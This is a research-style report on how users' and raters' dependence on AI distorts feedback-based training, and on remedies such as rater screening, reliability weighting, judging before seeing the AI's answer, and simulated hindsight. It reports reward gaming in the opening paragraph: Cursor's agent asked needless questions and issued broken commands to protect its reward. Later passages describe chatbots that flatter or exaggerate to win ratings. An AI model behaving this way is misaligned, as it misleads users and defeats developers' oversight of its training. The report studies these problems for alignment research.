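In coding, training on user reactions has produced the opposite problem. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent, Composer, on how customers respond to the agent's work. Part of the reward depends on the agent's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding examples with broken commands instead of counting them as failures. Cursor adjusted the training in response. According to a summary on daily.dev, the system improved the agent slightly overall, with users keeping 2.3% more of its edits and sending 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. Developers of companion or advice chatbots don't have a sign of trouble that is as easy to find in a log as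 a broken command.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) worked on Ash, a mental health chatbot for which dependence is a more obvious concern. They trained a model to predict 39 user behaviors, such as agreeing with the chatbot, gaining an insight or returning within a certain number of days, and then tested different mixtures of them as rewards in simulated conversations.

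Rewarding a chatbot only for users' agreement increased predicted return visits 95% as much as rewarding it for the best-balanced mixture of 26 signals. But rewards of this kind made the simulated users write shorter messages and express less distress. The researchers concluded that the users were merely disclosing less, though the change would look like successful therapy on a dashboard. Rewarding long messages was no better, because it led users to dwell on their problems. The balanced mixture avoided both effects, and a chatbot trained on it brought more real users back in a live test.

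More return visits could mean that Ash helps people or that people have come to depend on it. Zhu and colleagues use return visits because the company records them automatically, while symptom questionnaires are burdensome and many users don't complete them. They also cite evidence that people who use Ash more improve more on a depression questionnaire. This favors the first explanation, but people who are already getting better may find it easier to keep using the app, and someone can become less depressed and more dependent at the same time.

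## Screening and weighting dependent raters

If raters who depend on an assistant miss more errors than other raters, a developer could exclude their ratings or give them less weight. It would first have to identify these raters, or at least find out whose judgments are poor.

### Ways to measure dependence

The simplest way to identify dependent raters is to ask them, but in the survey by Milton and colleagues, people who described themselves as dependent did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires. The six questions that Beck and colleagues asked their workers cover attitudes to AI and automation, so they would identify people who are enthusiastic about AI rather than people who depend on it. Paid raters would also soon learn which answers lose them work.

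Usage records don't require raters to be honest, but they measure how much someone relies on an assistant, and a heavy user may be able to work without one. The records also cover only the developer's own products, and a paid rater may depend on a competitor's.

A developer could instead use a model to look for signs of dependence in users' conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did. Their "mild" level covers users who check with Claude habitually or feel uncomfortable without it but still function normally. The model's label was usually within one level of a human's, but a one-level error is enough to confuse mildly dependent users with moderately dependent ones.

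Dependence is also rarely visible in a single conversation, so false alarms could outnumber correct detections. Suppose 1 conversation in 390 actually shows moderate or severe dependence, which is the rate the classifier found. If a classifier caught 90% of these conversations and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, about four in five of its flags would still be wrong. Reading all of a person's conversations together would help, but Sharma and colleagues examined each transcript separately to protect privacy.

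### Seeded errors

Seeded errors are known mistakes that a developer places in a rating task to measure how often raters catch them. They don't measure how much raters depend on AI assistants.

If a rater has a true detection rate of d and sees n seeded errors, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}}$$

With 20 errors and a detection rate of 0.4, the standard error is about 0.11, so the true rate could easily be between 0.2 and 0.6. That range includes 0.31, and in the earlier example training rewarded the wrong answer when the rate was below 0.31. With 100 errors, the standard error falls to about 0.05.

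A test with twenty errors is enough to tell very good raters from very bad ones. If a developer keeps only raters who catch more than half of the errors, it will misjudge fewer than 1% of those whose true catch rate is 0.2 or 0.8. But a rater with a true catch rate of 0.4 will pass about 13% of the time.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a good test item for raters who compare answers. It recommends items that have a clear right answer and look like the rest of the work, and says a few tens to a hundred are needed. An experiment with 90 online workers compared such items with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". Workers who got every test item right were more accurate on the remaining questions than workers who got one wrong, and the difference was larger with the realistic items.

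Test items have been found cheaply by choosing pairs on which an existing reward model was most certain of the better answer. This is risky for detecting dependence. A reward model trained on dependent raters' judgments may be unsure about the errors those raters miss, or confidently wrong about them, so those errors would either be left out of the test or appear with the wrong answer marked as right. The method also favors easy pairs, and workers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught most copying errors but few rule violations. A developer would do better to have experts write errors of the kinds current assistants make. Some of these should be errors that chatbots miss, since otherwise a rater could pass by pasting both answers into a chatbot.

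Having experts check a random sample of each rater's ordinary work takes many labels. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to tell a fully careful rater from a somewhat careless one. Many of the pairs were close calls, on which even careful people disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing raters some pairs twice and checking whether they choose the same answer, which is cheaper and needs no expert. But a rater who always picks the more confident-sounding answer would pass this test perfectly.

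### What exclusion gains and costs

In the earlier example, raters compare a correct answer with a more polished wrong one. Suppose 30% of the labels come from dependent raters who catch 20% of errors, and the rest come from raters who catch 80%. The pooled detection rate is 62%, and raters prefer the correct answer in about 70% of comparisons. If the developer excludes the dependent raters, that figure rises to 82%. Under the earlier assumptions about training, the share of the trained model's answers that are wrong falls from 15% to 5%.

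Exclusion discards 30% of the labels. With 1,000 labels on pairs of this kind, the estimated win rate would have a standard error of less than 2 percentage points with or without the excluded labels, which is small compared with the 12-point bias that exclusion removes. At 50 cents a label, the developer could replace the lost labels for $150.

Excluding dependent raters matters more if they are concentrated in one subject. If they supply 80% of the labels on companionship, excluding them makes the standard error of estimates there about 2.2 times as large. Many of the remaining raters may never have wanted companionship from an AI, so they may be poor judges of what helps someone who does.

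The gain also shrinks if the developer can't identify dependent raters reliably. A screen that catches half of them and wrongly removes 10% of the others would discard 22% of the labels and raise the correct answer's share of wins from 70% to only about 75%.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Instead of excluding raters, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is and weight their votes accordingly. The standard method, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, needs several raters per item but no answer key. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference data. In outline, it works like this:

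1. Take the majority's choice on each pair as the provisional right answer.
2. For each rater, work out how often they choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie when each of these is provisionally right.
3. Recalculate the probability that each option is right, giving more weight to raters with better records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first prefers answer A and the other two prefer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better at the outset, the odds in favor of A are now

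$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 4$$

so A is better with a probability of 80%, even though it lost the vote.

The method assumes that raters make errors independently, and shared dependence on an assistant could violate this assumption. Suppose that the more polished answer in every pair is wrong, and that four of five raters always choose it while the fifth always chooses the correct one. The method will rate the four as perfectly reliable and the fifth as always wrong. Repeating the steps won't correct this, because each round starts from the results of the last. Seeded errors can help, because the developer knows which answer in those pairs is correct and can keep that fixed throughout the calculation.

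A newer method weights individual comparisons, so it doesn't need the raters' identities, which is better for privacy. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, the probability that the recorded choice matches the true preference. A comparison with a weight of 0.5 has no influence, and one with a weight below that counts as evidence for the other answer. However, the method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and identifies unreliable ones by their poor fit with the rest. If most raters miss a certain kind of error, it will treat the comparisons from the few who catch it as unreliable.

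### Correcting for generosity

Unlike comparisons, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings depend partly on how generous the user is in general. One remedy is to subtract each user's average rating from their individual ratings. If a user approves of 90% of replies, a thumbs-up from them counts as +0.1 and a thumbs-down as -0.9. For someone who approves of 60%, the values are +0.4 and -0.6. In the earlier example, validating replies had an 18-point lead only because generous users received most of them, and this adjustment removes that lead.

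Subtracting each rater's average from their ratings doesn't remove a preference for one kind of reply. Suppose a dependent user gets equal numbers of validating and corrective replies, and approves of every validating reply and 60% of the corrective ones. Their average is 80%, so after the subtraction validating replies score 20 points above average and corrective ones 20 points below, which is the same 40-point gap as before.

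Subtracting each user's average rating can also remove approval that the assistant earned. An experienced user who asks good questions may get better answers than other people, and the adjustment would discount their higher ratings as generosity. Most users also rate too rarely to have a meaningful average. If a user has rated only once, that rating equals their average, so subtracting the average leaves zero. Anthropic couldn't make the adjustment because it detaches ratings from user IDs.

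Developers can have all raters score the same few reference answers, so that differences between their scores can't come from differences in what they were shown. Suppose experts give three reference answers 2, 5 and 8 points out of 10, and a rater gives them 5, 6.5 and 8. This rater is generous to weak answers and uses only half the range the experts use, so a 7 from this rater on another answer corresponds to a 6 on the experts' scale. If some reference answers come in two versions, one with flattery and one without, the developer can also estimate how many points a rater adds for flattery. Scores can't be converted this way for a rater who gives every reference answer a 7, because that rater's scores don't separate good answers from bad ones.

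The table shows what each correction can do about the three claimed harms.

| Correction | Inflated ratings | Missed errors | Less independent judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding raters | Helps if the screen finds those who inflate | Helps if the remaining raters catch the errors | Helps if the remaining raters don't share the same influence |
| Weighting by reliability | Does little | Helps if most raters catch the errors, or if seeded errors anchor the estimate | Can make it worse by rewarding agreement |
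| Subtracting the user's average | Removes general generosity only | No effect | No effect |
| Common reference answers | Remove general generosity, and a fixed bonus for flattery if they test for it | No effect | No effect |

None of these methods can recover a judgment that the rater never formed, as when the rater copies a choice from a chatbot. Raters who answer for themselves may not have formed one either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. This person probably had no real opinion of the greeting. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Some may have forgotten what they chose, but the result suggests that many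 recorded preferences are weak.

### What filtering has done in practice

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters. They used data from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people rated on a 100-point scale how harmful it would be for an AI to fulfill various requests. For each person, the researchers compared how much ratings varied among requests on the same theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied among randomly chosen requests. They counted people as consistent if their ratings varied little within a theme.

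The more consistent half rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Filtering would therefore make the data stricter as well as less noisy. According to the paper, removing the inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. In a simulation in the appendix with five raters per request, 17 verdicts changed when only consistent raters took part and 11 when only inconsistent ones did. If the 18.6% includes both sets of changes, removing the inconsistent raters alone had a smaller effect.

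It's also unclear whether the new verdicts are better. A rater who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones on the same theme will give more varied verdicts than one who condemns the whole theme, so careful judgment may count as inconsistency.

Still, the study gives developers reason to be wary of screening raters by type of person. Age, education, income, politics and psychological traits barely predicted how consistent a rater was. The analysis did not include AI use, so dependence on AI might predict consistency better, but a developer would have to show that it does before using it to exclude anyone.

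Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered data. Huang and colleagues trained models after applying their version of Dawid and Skene's method to about 10,500 comparisons by 227 raters and giving less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed. With one common training method, a small Llama model's win rate on a test of difficult requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while a Qwen model's fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of their other results showed gains, some of them large. But an AI judge picks the winning responses on this test, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model makes fewer errors.

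Despite its gains, the method left fewer usable labels than a simple vote. It classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under the vote, and ties can't be used in this kind of training. Most of the raters with very low reliability scores had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate. A developer that excluded everyone below a cutoff would have removed people mainly because they were new.

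*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) suggests a test for product users that needs no answer key. The assistant occasionally shows two replies, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's reply more often than careless users, who pick at random. In experiments with simulated users, training on only the most attentive 80% raised the new model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 67% to 68% in another. Stricter filtering eventually made results worse because too little data remained.

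This test would probably miss dependent users, because they may read both replies attentively and choose the more polished one, which will often come from the stronger model. It could also exclude careful users whose questions both models answer equally well, since their choices would look random.

### The dispute over excluding dependent raters

Developers already remove raters who click at random, and supporters of screening can argue that they should also remove raters with a known bias, whatever its cause. Supporters can add that nobody has a right to influence how an assistant answers millions of other people, and that people whose ratings are excluded can still use the product. Exclusion may even protect dependent users. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, training would not have rewarded the chatbot for encouraging vulnerable users' harmful habits if the data had not included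 those users' approval.

Opponents can reply that dependent users often know things that other raters don't. A man with severe dyslexia who needs an assistant to read his mail is clearly dependent, but he can judge better than most people whether its summaries are usable. If the developer discards his ratings, the assistant will improve for people who need it less. *PluriHarms* supports the broader point that disagreement can carry information, since predictions that took account of who was rating were more accurate than those based on consensus.

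Privacy is another objection. To identify dependent users, a company would have to link each user's conversations over time and label some users as unable to cope alone. That is close to a medical judgment, made without consent, and the label could be useful for other purposes, such as advertising. Paid raters who were wrongly labeled could lose income.

Screening could also remove people whose trust is reasonable. Someone who accepts an assistant's answers in a field where it is nearly always right may be judging well. Without such people, the pool might contain too many who dislike AI. The skeptics in the experiment by Beck and colleagues also rejected more of the correct statements, so a model trained on skeptics' ratings might learn to hedge correct answers.

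### Screening on accuracy instead

A developer can avoid much of this dispute by testing how well people catch errors in answers and using the results, not raters' dependence on AI, to decide whom to keep. The test uses only work that raters already do for the developer, so nobody has to read their private conversations.

The test has to include correct answers as well as seeded errors, so that it doesn't favor people who object to everything. The developer can then score each rater by subtracting the percentage of correct answers they reject from the percentage of errors they catch. In the earlier table of made-up rates, the skeptic and the enthusiast would both score 40 points (65 minus 25 and 55 minus 15). This score is less precise than a detection rate alone. With 20 items of each kind, its standard error is about 14 points, which is a reason to retest people near the cutoff before excluding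 them.

Accuracy screening only partly answers the objection about silencing people, because dependent raters will fail more often if dependence does lower accuracy. But the developer can exclude them only from the subjects they fail in. If the man with dyslexia misses errors in tax advice, his ratings of tax answers should count for less, but that is no reason to ignore his opinion of a summary.

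The larger problem is that seeded errors only work on questions with a right answer, and the questions where human ratings matter most often don't have one. On those questions, a developer can only check whether raters agree with each other or with their own earlier ratings, and neither check would detect a preference for flattery that the raters share. Customers are also hard to test. Cai and Li point out that a company can't choose what its users ask, and deliberately giving wrong answers to people who need help would be indefensible.

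Screening paid raters with an accuracy test makes sense when they judge factual answers, code or summaries, and developers could do it without knowing whether dependence caused anyone's mistakes. The evidence doesn't justify excluding the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of customers whom a classifier labels as dependent. Developers could find out whether dependent raters miss more errors by giving paid raters who take the accuracy test a voluntary questionnaire about their AI use and keeping the answers separate from decisions about their work.

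## Changing how and when ratings are collected

A developer can also keep all its raters and change the task so that people who rely on assistants still give useful judgments. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, mostly with people making decisions with an AI's advice. The researchers did not study people who depend on AI separately, so the results show only what helps people in general.

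### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions but misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

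In the ordinary designs, participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. In the forcing designs, they either decided first and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs, still well below the 49% that people achieved without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably, so the results don't show that deciding first works better than waiting or clicking.

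*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the order more directly with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, who read about classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group chose before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise, while another saw the advice first. When the advice was misleading, 53.5% of the first group's final answers matched the experts' answer, compared with 37.3% of the second group's. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss from choosing first. Yan did not register the analysis in advance.

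If errors were detected at these rates in the earlier example of a correct answer and a more polished wrong one, judging first would make the correct answer win 65% of comparisons instead of 54%. After training, the model would give the correct answer 77% of the time instead of 58%.

Raters have to see an answer to rate it, so judging first would mean answering the question themselves first. A rater who gets the question about pasta at 3,000 meters would write down that water boils at a lower temperature there before seeing the two answers. If comparing two answers takes four minutes and writing a short one first adds two, the same budget pays for a third fewer ratings. That may be worthwhile, since losing 30% of the labels did little harm in the previous section's example.

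A rater who depends on an assistant may be unable to write their own answer, or may get one from a chatbot. The developer can manage the first problem by letting raters answer "I don't know" and passing the question to someone else. Using a chatbot, however, would defeat the purpose of asking for the rater's own answer. Raters may also mark down a good answer because it differs from theirs, although Yan found no clear sign of this.

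The main objection to judging first is that it can't correct an error the person already shares with the AI. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had people decide whether two photos showed the same person. In one condition, the AI's verdict appeared only if it contradicted the person's first decision. Participants in that condition accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when the verdict was always visible. But in another 1.9% they had made the AI's mistake on their own, so the verdict didn't appear. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better than when the verdict was always visible.

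Having raters write their own answer before they see the assistant's protects against deference during the task, but not against what they learned before it. A rater who has picked up a misconception from months of using an assistant would write it down as their own answer.

A less demanding form of cognitive forcing is to ask people a question about the AI's output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to their mental load. Asking them what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although users found it more helpful. Asking both questions brought no further benefit.

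Buçinca and colleagues also found that people liked and trusted the AI less in the designs where they performed best when it was wrong, so raters' preferences are a poor guide to which design to use. A developer can require paid raters to use a form they dislike, but customers would probably stop rating.

Cognitive forcing may also mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among these participants, it raised the share of fully correct choices from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. If people who dislike mental effort are more likely to become dependent on AI, cognitive forcing would help dependent raters least.

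### Rating after the consequences

Asking for ratings later could help because people who can't tell whether advice is right may still be able to tell whether it worked. The cook in the mountains can notice that the pasta is hard without knowing any physics. Later ratings could also capture regret over messages that Claude wrote and the fading appeal that Kirk and colleagues observed, but they would miss false beliefs that users never discover.

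Collecting ratings after users have seen the real consequences of advice is difficult. Many users would not answer a follow-up question, and those who did might be unusually pleased or angry. The developer would also have to link the later rating to the original conversation, and so keep more data about its users. Later ratings can also be misleading, because good advice sometimes turns out badly.

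*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences of a user's choice instead of waiting for them. In the paper's main example, a customer needs a television with a certain feature and asks a shop's chatbot, which has information on the features of three televisions. The customer chooses one, and a language model simulates the outcome, such as the television lacking the feature. The rater judges the chatbot only after this simulation. During training, a language model also played the customer and the rater.

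The method changes what the chatbot can gain by exaggerating. A rater who judges immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, so the chatbot can get a better rating by making the rater more optimistic. If the model that simulates the outcome has no access to the conversation, false claims can't improve the simulated outcome.

Liang and colleagues tested the trained chatbots by having 200 people each use one in a fictional purchase. The participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the product they had bought met their requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

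| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

Simulated hindsight worked here partly because the outcome was simple, since a television either has the feature or lacks it. The simulation didn't have to be very good. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase from -1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. A small model trained on immediate ratings averaged -0.71. When trained on hindsight ratings, it averaged 0.18 if a much larger model simulated the outcomes and 0.12 if the small model simulated them itself.

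Simulated hindsight removes a reason to deceive, but it does not correct honest mistakes. If the assistant says that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains and the simulating model makes the same error, it will predict well-cooked pasta and the rater will approve of the wrong answer. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel with a sister, nobody can look up how she would react, so the simulation would be one more AI opinion, which a rater who relies on AI might accept as readily as the first. Simulated hindsight can therefore replace real hindsight where the relevant facts are on record, as with purchases and bookings. In other cases, a developer would first have to compare its simulations with what later happened to a sample of real users.

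Hindsight can also be incomplete. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had them. The customer got a suitable dishwasher and never learned about the cheaper one. Showing raters the outcome of every option would reveal such omissions, but this is easier to do in a simulation than in real life.

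The simulated raters are another weak point. Their preferences matched the majority of real people in all ten scenarios that Liang and colleagues checked, but ten is a small sample. Simulated raters who agreed with the majority 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

### Help with checking

Raters may miss fewer errors if they get help looking for them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Online workers judged whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker did the same by searching the web, selecting quotes, reasoning about them and giving a verdict with a confidence score.

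The fact-checker was correct on 87.7% of the sentences, and the workers' majority vote was correct on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the workers were more accurate (71.3% compared with 60.5%). Using human judgments only for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave separate groups of workers different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how several of these parts affected workers' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences, compared with working alone.

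| What workers saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | Better (79.3%, up from 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0%, compared with 61.5%) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
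| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Workers over-relied on the fact-checker when they saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence score, despite several warnings that it could be wrong. Quotes and search results were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall.

Using an AI fact-checker to counter raters' dependence on AI is somewhat circular, because a rater who trusts assistants too much may also trust the fact-checker too much. A fact-checker built on the same model that wrote the answers may also share their errors. The results from Jain and colleagues support a partial solution, in which the AI supplies evidence and the rater makes the judgment. If an answer recommends 400 milligrams of a medicine and the fact-checker quotes a package leaflet that gives a maximum of 200, the rater can see the conflict without relying on the AI's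 judgment.

Seeing the same quotes could also make raters' errors more alike, but their judgments remained partly independent. In a further round, individual workers with quotes judged 75% of the difficult sentences correctly, and their majority vote was correct on 85%. A majority vote would not have helped if they had all made the same mistakes. Using these votes for the difficult sentences raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, although some workers had practiced in earlier rounds, which may explain part of the gain.

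The choice of evidence can still mislead people. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, people overrelied on AI explanations when fact-checking, which is one reason to show them sources instead. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations tied closely to specific evidence did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation, but it warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. An AI that looks for evidence to support a false claim can often find a page that repeats it.

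Assistance can also stop being useful over time. When Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of workers, individuals working without help judged 82.7% of sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Showing them quotes no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing them the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now reduced accuracy. Practice may have helped more than assistance did, though the rise may also reflect weaker workers dropping out. A developer worried about dependence could therefore use assistance to train raters and withdraw it as they improve.

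### Experts, written principles and automatic checks

Developers can also ask experts to judge responses. Experts have subject knowledge that raters who rely on the AI may lack, but an AI's suggestions can mislead them too. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

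Experts also disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used shared instructions to rate 360 AI replies to messages about mental health. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities they rated, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous.

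If one psychiatrist's ratings have a reliability of 0.2, a developer would need to average the ratings of 16 psychiatrists to reach 0.8, assuming their differences are random. Jafari and colleagues found that some psychiatrists consistently rated higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Asking psychiatrists to compare answers instead of scoring them would remove the effect of some being stricter overall, but not their disagreements about what good care is. In interviews, some emphasized safety, others keeping the person engaged, and others cultural context. A psychiatrist who emphasizes safety might favor a reply that immediately gives a crisis number, while one who emphasizes engagement might favor a reply that keeps the person talking. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings erases real professional positions, and they recommend training methods that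 preserve the disagreement.

Developers can look for inflated ratings on a question about tax by comparing users' approval with expert opinion. This is harder for emotional support because the three psychiatrists disagreed, so whether a dependent user's rating looks inflated could depend on which expert the developer asks. Three psychiatrists can't represent the whole profession, though.

Another option is to have an AI judge responses against written principles. This avoids the habits of individual raters, and people can think more carefully about a principle than about one of a thousand comparisons. Someone who enjoys flattery in the moment might still endorse a rule against it. But people still have to write the principles and check how the AI applies them, as Jain and colleagues point out, and the AI judge may itself have been trained on human ratings. The three psychiatrists would probably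 also write different principles from one another.

Automatic checks avoid human taste altogether, but they have to be thorough, and they can't replace raters on questions of tone or personal advice.

### What developers say they do

After OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in 2025, it gave a detailed account of how it used customer ratings. It still described thumbs ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to experts who spend time with a model before release. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them directly.

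These changes mostly affect how OpenAI decides whether to release a model, and the company did not say that it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Volunteer testers may give more informative feedback than a click, but they are probably keener on AI than most customers. OpenAI acknowledged that many people now depend on its models in daily life, and that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the release process. It did not mention using a different method to collect ratings from people who depend on ChatGPT.

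Among other developers, Cursor comes closest to collecting ratings after users have seen the consequences of the AI's output. It trains its coding agent on customers' responses, and customers can run the code before they respond.
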